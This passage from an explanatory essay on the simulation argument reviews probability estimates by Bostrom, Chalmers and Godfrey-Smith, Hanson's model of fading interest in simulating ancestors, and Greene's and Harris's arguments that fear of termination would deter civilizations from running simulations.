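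Bostrom has since moved away from dividing probability equally among the three propositions. He told Fridman that an equal division wasn't necessarily the best supported one. When Carroll asked him on Mindscape whether we are probably in a simulation, he said that he tended to "punt on that question". He did say that each proposition should get a non-trivial probability, though one of them might deserve most of the total.

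In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom says he avoids giving a number partly because it could suggest a precision he doesn't have. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions. His remark there about overconfidence applies equally to people who find it obvious that nobody would bother and to people who find it obvious that somebody would.

In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers says he is at least 50% confident that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible. He is also at least 50% confident that, if they are possible, civilizations will create many of them, "given that it just requires some civilizations" to do so eventually. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at least 25% that we are simulated. If both figures are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance that such simulations are possible but never created in large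 numbers. Lack of interest accounts for only part of that 25%, because civilizations might also go extinct first.

Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+* lists "Nonsims will choose not to make sims" and "Simulators will avoid creating conscious sims" as separate sim blockers. An ancestor-simulation contains conscious people by definition, so either could make Bostrom's second proposition true. Chalmers argues that we can't know that any of the blockers holds. His case against a general refusal relies on numbers, as Bostrom's does. According to a review of *Reality+* (2022), he grants that some civilizations may not bother, but argues that if even one in a million did, it could create trillions of simulated people, who would vastly outnumber the unsimulated. But if each unsimulated civilization contains 100 billion people, a million of them contain 100,000 trillion, so a few trillion simulated people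 would be a small minority. The argument still works if the one civilization runs trillions of simulations, each with a whole population.

Godfrey-Smith is much more skeptical. Chalmers suggested in 2024 that even a doubter should give at least 10% credence to conscious humanlike simulations being possible and another 10% to their being created in large numbers, which would leave a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10%. But he thinks it far less than 1% likely that simulating many billions of people in enough detail to include their hot showers and skateboard crashes is feasible and that "someone bothers" to do it. His figures imply a probability of less than one in a thousand that most humanlike beings are simulated.

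Godfrey-Smith says that feasibility and motivation are connected, because a harder project takes more commitment. He also thinks it would take a peculiar malice to create a world with malaria, a point he borrows from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Difficulty is a reason to expect a smaller N_I, but Bostrom's estimates leave room for simulations to need a million times more computing power. So unless Godfrey-Smith rejects those estimates, he has to attribute most of the improbability to motive. He may be right that very few posthumans would be so malicious, or so indifferent to suffering. But very few would be enough, unless something prevented them from acting in almost every civilization.

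## Have later critics found a reason that would hold almost everywhere?

Bostrom mentions reasons nearly all posthuman civilizations might abstain, such as a moral ban or a loss of desire, but he doesn't argue that any of them is likely. Later writers have argued for two other reasons. Robin Hanson thinks posthumans may simulate many of their ancestors but will care too little about people as remote as us. Others argue that a civilization that might be simulated has reason to fear its simulators will shut it down if it runs its own simulations.

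### Fading interest

Hanson told Horgan in an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he doubts he lives in a simulation because he doubts "the future is that interested in simulating us". He pointed out that people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers.

Hanson has also built a simple model of this idea. It assumes that ancestor-simulations are already possible and that population grows forever as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is the time from now. A constant fraction a of the population is simulated ancestors. Most of them come from the recent past, and the share from a period t units back falls as e^(−bgt), where b measures how fast interest fades relative to population growth. Going back through each doubling of the population, the share falls by half if b is 1 and by about 56% if b is 1.2.

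The model gives the number of simulated people from our era who will ever live, relative to the number of original ones:

1. At time t, there are a × e^(gt) simulated ancestors for every person alive now.
2. The shares for all past periods must add up to 1, so the share from t units back is b × g × e^(−bgt) per unit of time.
3. Multiplying these gives a × b × g × e^(−(b−1)gt) simulated people from our era per unit of time, for each original.
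4. If b is greater than 1, adding this up over the whole future gives F = a × b / (b − 1).

Someone who seems to live in our era then has a chance S = F / (F + 1) of being simulated, which has the same form as Bostrom's formula for f_sim. In Hanson's main example, a is 0.1 and b is 1.2, so F is 0.6 and S is 3/8. If only one person in a thousand is a simulated ancestor, F is 0.006 and S is about 0.6%.

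A delay makes the chance smaller. If simulations can't begin until c units of time from now, the sum in the last step starts at c instead of zero, which multiplies F by e^(−(b−1)gc). In the main example, a delay during which the population grew a thousandfold would cut F from 0.6 to about 0.15, and S to about 13%.

Hanson's evidence that b is greater than 1 comes from how often books mention particular years. Mentions of 1880, 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960 fell much faster after each year had passed than world population grew, and population has doubled roughly every 40 to 60 years over the past century. The Long Now Foundation's *Presentism in Google Books* describes research on such mentions by people who helped develop Google's tool for counting words in scanned books. A passage from their paper, quoted in the blog post *Presentism*, reports that mentions of "1951" stayed high for three years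 and then halved over the next fifteen. If mentions kept halving every fifteen years, b would be between about 2.7 and 4. With a at 0.1, S would be 12% to 14%.

Hanson (2020), in *Sim Argument Confidence*, added evidence from historical stories and games. Going back through the farming era, population falls by about half every thousand years, but he thinks our interest falls much faster, so that we are far less than half as interested in the year 500 as in 1500. The ancient societies that interest us, such as Greece, Rome, China and Egypt, are the ones most like us or with the most influence on us, and even they appear in few of our stories and games.

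He also expects our descendants to become very different from us as they adapt to new environments. They might spend much less of their income on stories and games, and would prefer stories and games about creatures like themselves. If they also lived near subsistence, and a conscious simulated person cost nearly as much to support as one of them, they would rarely create conscious people for entertainment.

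### How fast must interest fade?

Hanson's result depends heavily on b. The table gives S for several values of b, again assuming that growth never stops. Hanson calculated only the two cases where b is 1.2, but the rest follow from his formula.

| b | S if a = 0.1 | S if a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 0.375 | 0.006 |
| 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1.001 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

If b is 1 or less, the sum has no limit, and S approaches 1 however small a is. Real growth would presumably stop at some point, which helps Hanson's argument but doesn't always keep S small. Suppose that the population grows by a factor of 10²⁴ and then dies out. (By Bostrom's estimates, fewer than a billion planet-sized computers could support that many human minds.) If a is 0.001, S is then about 5% when b is 1 and about 69% when b is 0.9.

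The evidence from books covers only a century or so, whereas the sum depends on the whole future. Anders Sandberg has analyzed the mentions of years more carefully, and Hanson takes the results to show that, a century after a given year, interest in it is still falling faster than population grows. The results are useful for that first century, but they give little indication of whether the decline continues at the same rate for a million years, or slows once only the people with a lasting interest in a period are left.

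A commenter on Hanson's 2020 post found a less regular pattern in Google searches. Ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece attracted about as much interest as the First World War, and the Middle Ages attracted more. Interest seems to depend heavily on what happened in a period, not just on how long ago it was. Hanson allows for this when he says that people like us probably won't feature in many simulations unless we "happen to be especially interesting". Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, think we are, and expect the twenty-first century and the origin of the first artificial general intelligence to be popular subjects for simulation.

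Another reader objected that some kinds of attention hardly fade at all. A physics textbook written a billion years from now will still have to describe protons, and a history of physics will still have to mention who discovered them. Multiplying the population by a trillion trillion wouldn't shrink that passage to less than one character. Hanson replied that little historical effort is spread evenly over past periods, and that most of it doesn't go into detailed simulations. That is true of most historical effort. But with b at 1.2, the share of simulated ancestors who come from our era would fall by a factor of more than 10²⁸ during that population growth, and very little steady interest would be enough to prevent so steep a fall.

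The model also leaves out simulators who aren't our descendants. Turchin and colleagues argue that alien civilizations might simulate us to estimate what other civilizations are like and why they haven't met any. Cultural distance wouldn't deter them, since they'd be trying to learn about unfamiliar civilizations. Hanson doubts that simulating the entire histories of many possible civilizations would be a sensible way to prepare for meeting aliens.

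In Hanson's main example, F is 0.6, which means that over their entire future our descendants simulate fewer people from our era than originally lived in it. If just one of those descendants reran the era ten times, F would exceed 10 and S would be above 0.9. Hanson's model therefore also requires a convergence among posthumans: practically none of them can ever take a serious interest in simulating us, however interested they are in simulating their recent ancestors.

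Hanson's point about subsistence incomes is the best answer to the possibility that a lone enthusiast would simulate us. Simulating all of human history takes about as much computation as running one human mind for five trillion years, and nobody living near subsistence could afford that. But a few people could be very rich even if average incomes were low, and research institutes or governments might also be able to pay. For Hanson's point to rule out such simulations, wealth would have to be spread very evenly, or its owners would all have to be indifferent to us.

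### The danger of being shut down

Termination risk could deter even a civilization that was fascinated by us. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, begins with a practical problem for simulators. If they run billions of ancestor-simulations on a huge computer, and the people inside build similar computers and do the same, the original computer has to do the work for every level. The demand on it could then grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a program like this.

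The simulators could instead change the simulation so that its inhabitants' computers failed or the inhabitants lost interest in building them. Greene thinks this would spoil a simulation meant for historical research, because it would no longer show what people like the simulators' ancestors would have done. A civilization also could not reassure itself by programming its simulations to stop before their inhabitants started running simulations, because doing so would be evidence that its own simulators, if it had any, had done the same.

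Greene illustrates the resulting decision with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is already in one of the simulations, running the program will kill her.

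Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program if Margaret is unsimulated, −1 to running it if she is simulated, and 0 to not running it. If p is the probability that she is simulated, running the program has an expected value of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, so it is worth doing only if p is below one half. But p depends on what she expects to do. If she is inclined to run the program, the original Margaret probably was too, so she is probably simulated and shouldn't run it. If she is inclined not to run it, the original Margaret probably didn't, so she is probably unsimulated and could safely run it.

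What Margaret should do depends on the theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, she should judge each option by what choosing it would indicate about her situation. Running the program would indicate that she is probably simulated, so she should refrain. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and some of its defenders think the theory gives no stable answer in such cases. Greene thinks running the program is intuitively irrational, and that if Margaret expects to refrain for reasons the original Margaret would share, she should conclude that she is not simulated.

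He tentatively applies the same reasoning to civilizations. We can't be sure that our simulators, if we have any, would shut us down for simulating others, but being shut down would do far more harm than any simulation would do good. He compares running such a simulation to an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the experiment would destroy the world, he says, the rewards would have to be extreme for the research to continue.

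### Harris's case for the second proposition

Harris argues that the risk of termination will lead almost all posthuman civilizations to abstain. If the first two propositions were false, he reasons, unsimulated civilizations would create many simulations, whose inhabitants would create more, and so on. If we were simulated, we'd have no reason to think we were near the bottom of this hierarchy. But the computers in base reality, the unsimulated world that supports all the others, have finite power, so the levels can't continue forever. Eventually somebody would start a simulation that the system couldn't support, which Harris calls a "back-breaking simulation". The people in base reality might hardly notice the failure, but it could destroy everyone in the levels that depended on the overloaded computers.

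A civilization might reply that its own simulation is very unlikely to be the one that overloads the system. Harris gives three answers. First, if that reasoning worked for one civilization, it would work for all of them, yet some really are at risk. Second, a harmless simulation may contain people who go on to create the one that overloads the system. Third, simulators at lower levels, worried about their own survival, may shut down any simulation whose inhabitants start creating others, long before resources run out.

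Harris concludes that anyone who wants to survive and can't rule out being simulated has good reason not to run simulations. A great many civilizations could share this reason and so behave alike. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you still exist, so the reason would apply to historians, artists and paperclip maximizers.

The premise about finite computing power is plausible but not certain. Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) describes work by David Wolpert, who showed that a simulated universe doesn't mathematically have to be computationally weaker than the one simulating it, and that infinite chains of simulated universes are consistent. These are results about what is possible in principle. Our simulators might still have limited computers, and Harris needs only a reasonable suspicion that they do.

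Greene argues that ancestor-simulations would be more dangerous than other heavy computing because proving theorems takes a bounded and predictable amount of computation, whereas nested simulations multiply without limit unless something stops them. But a simulated civilization's simulations, and any nested inside them, all run on that civilization's own computers. If its simulators already model those machines in full, simulating a planet-sized computer takes about as much computing power whether it is proving theorems or running nested simulations. A posthuman civilization that has used its computers at full capacity for centuries has already survived much of the danger of overload.

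The remaining danger is that simulators object to nesting itself. Some might object if it ruined their research. Others might be eager to see what happens when a society begins to simulate, especially if they were about to do so themselves.

Bostrom says that simulators could stop their creations from using too much computing power, or could end a simulation without ending the people in it. He adds that unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run simulations of their own. Most civilizations would then abstain, as Harris would expect, yet nearly everyone would still be simulated. Harris's argument therefore requires civilizations in base reality to abstain because they don't know that they have nothing to fear.

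Harris also argues that successfully running a simulation can be evidence that you are not in one, since base reality has no lower level whose limits could make the attempt fail. Greene, following a remark by Bostrom, says instead that someone about to run ancestor-simulations should conclude that they are probably simulated. Thomas, drawing on work by the philosopher Peter Lewis, gives an example that helps settle this. An unsimulated world creates 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates 100 more, and no more are created after that. About 99% of all the worlds contain no simulations, so finding simulations in your own world is evidence that you are at or near the unsimulated level.

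How much this evidence matters depends on whether simulators allow nesting. In Thomas's example, 101 worlds contain simulations and 100 of those are simulated, so a civilization that succeeded in running simulations should still be about 99% confident that it was simulated. If simulators always prevented nesting, success would prove that a civilization was unsimulated. Harris accepts that the evidence is equivocal without an independent reason to expect limits on nesting, but he thinks the risk of termination provides one. In any case, a civilization that feared termination could get this evidence only by trying to run simulations and taking that risk.

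### Would everyone be afraid enough?

Humans have been reckless about nuclear weapons and climate change, so one might doubt that posthumans would be so careful. Harris replies that our apparent apathy comes mostly from ignorance and the difficulty of acting together. A civilization that refrains from simulating protects itself whatever anyone else does, whereas a country that cuts its emissions or gives up its weapons makes a sacrifice while others benefit. Civilizations able to run simulations would also understand the risks best, and their long survival is some evidence that they respond to dangers.

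Bostrom answered Harris in a short note on his website *The Simulation Argument*. He wrote that most people like us could still be simulated if "even a tiny fraction" of posthuman civilizations cared more about creating simulations than about reducing their own termination risk. The same is true if some members of a civilization occasionally ran ancestor-simulations against its wider interests.

Harris's replies give good reason to expect a typical civilization to be cautious, but they don't show that exceptions would be as rare as one in 100,000 or one in 100 million. His contrast with climate change also doesn't hold within a civilization. An enthusiast who runs a simulation gets all the enjoyment while exposing billions of others to the risk, which is the same collective problem that makes emissions hard to cut. The enthusiast would die too, but some people accept large risks for things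 they love, and someone who expects to die soon has less to lose. Turchin and colleagues think most of the likely kinds of simulation would end within a few hundred years anyway, and a civilization that believed this might see little point in restraint.

Greene discusses the worry that individuals might run simulations once the technology became trivial, and points out that it also applies to nuclear weapons or destructive nanobots. Either civilizations learn to control dangerous technologies, or they destroy themselves and Bostrom's first proposition is true.

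This reasoning works for nanobots because they kill off careless civilizations. Ancestor-simulations don't kill anyone in base reality, so an unsimulated civilization that ignores the risk of termination comes to no harm. It can go on to create more simulated people than the original populations of all the cautious civilizations combined. Surviving other dangers may have made civilizations careful in general, as Harris says, but nothing eliminates those that aren't.

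### Would the fear last?

A fear that makes simulations rare is somewhat circular. If civilizations accept Harris's argument, they should conclude that almost nobody runs ancestor-simulations, and so that they are probably not simulated themselves. They would then have much less to fear. Harris notices part of this at the end of his paper, where he remarks on the irony that our inability to rule out the simulation hypothesis contributes to the case against giving it a high probability.

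The fear needn't disappear. If a civilization considers termination 100,000 times as bad as running simulations would be good, it should abstain unless the probability that it is simulated is below about 1 in 100,000. If every civilization thought this way, they could all consistently believe that simulated people were rare, but not rare enough to make simulating safe. A civilization with Margaret's values, however, would go ahead at any probability below one half. The least cautious civilizations therefore determine how rare simulated people can be, even if nearly all the others are very afraid of termination.

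Civilizations that followed evidential decision theory would abstain more reliably. They would treat their own decision to simulate as evidence that civilizations like theirs do so, and therefore that they were probably simulated themselves. Believing that they were unsimulated wouldn't tempt them to start, because they would believe this only as long as they expected to abstain. But this reasoning works only if their own choice is good evidence of what their possible simulators chose. That assumption is reasonable for Margaret, whose simulator would be another version of herself, but much less so for a civilization whose simulators might be aliens.

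Greene says that if our simulators were irrational or didn't mind the risk of termination, the reasons for abstaining would be stronger, because a civilization could no longer infer from its own restraint that it was unsimulated. He is right about the reasons for abstaining, but such simulators are the exceptions Bostrom has in mind. The more likely they are to exist in sufficient numbers, the more reason everyone else has to fear termination, and the less likely the second proposition is to be true.
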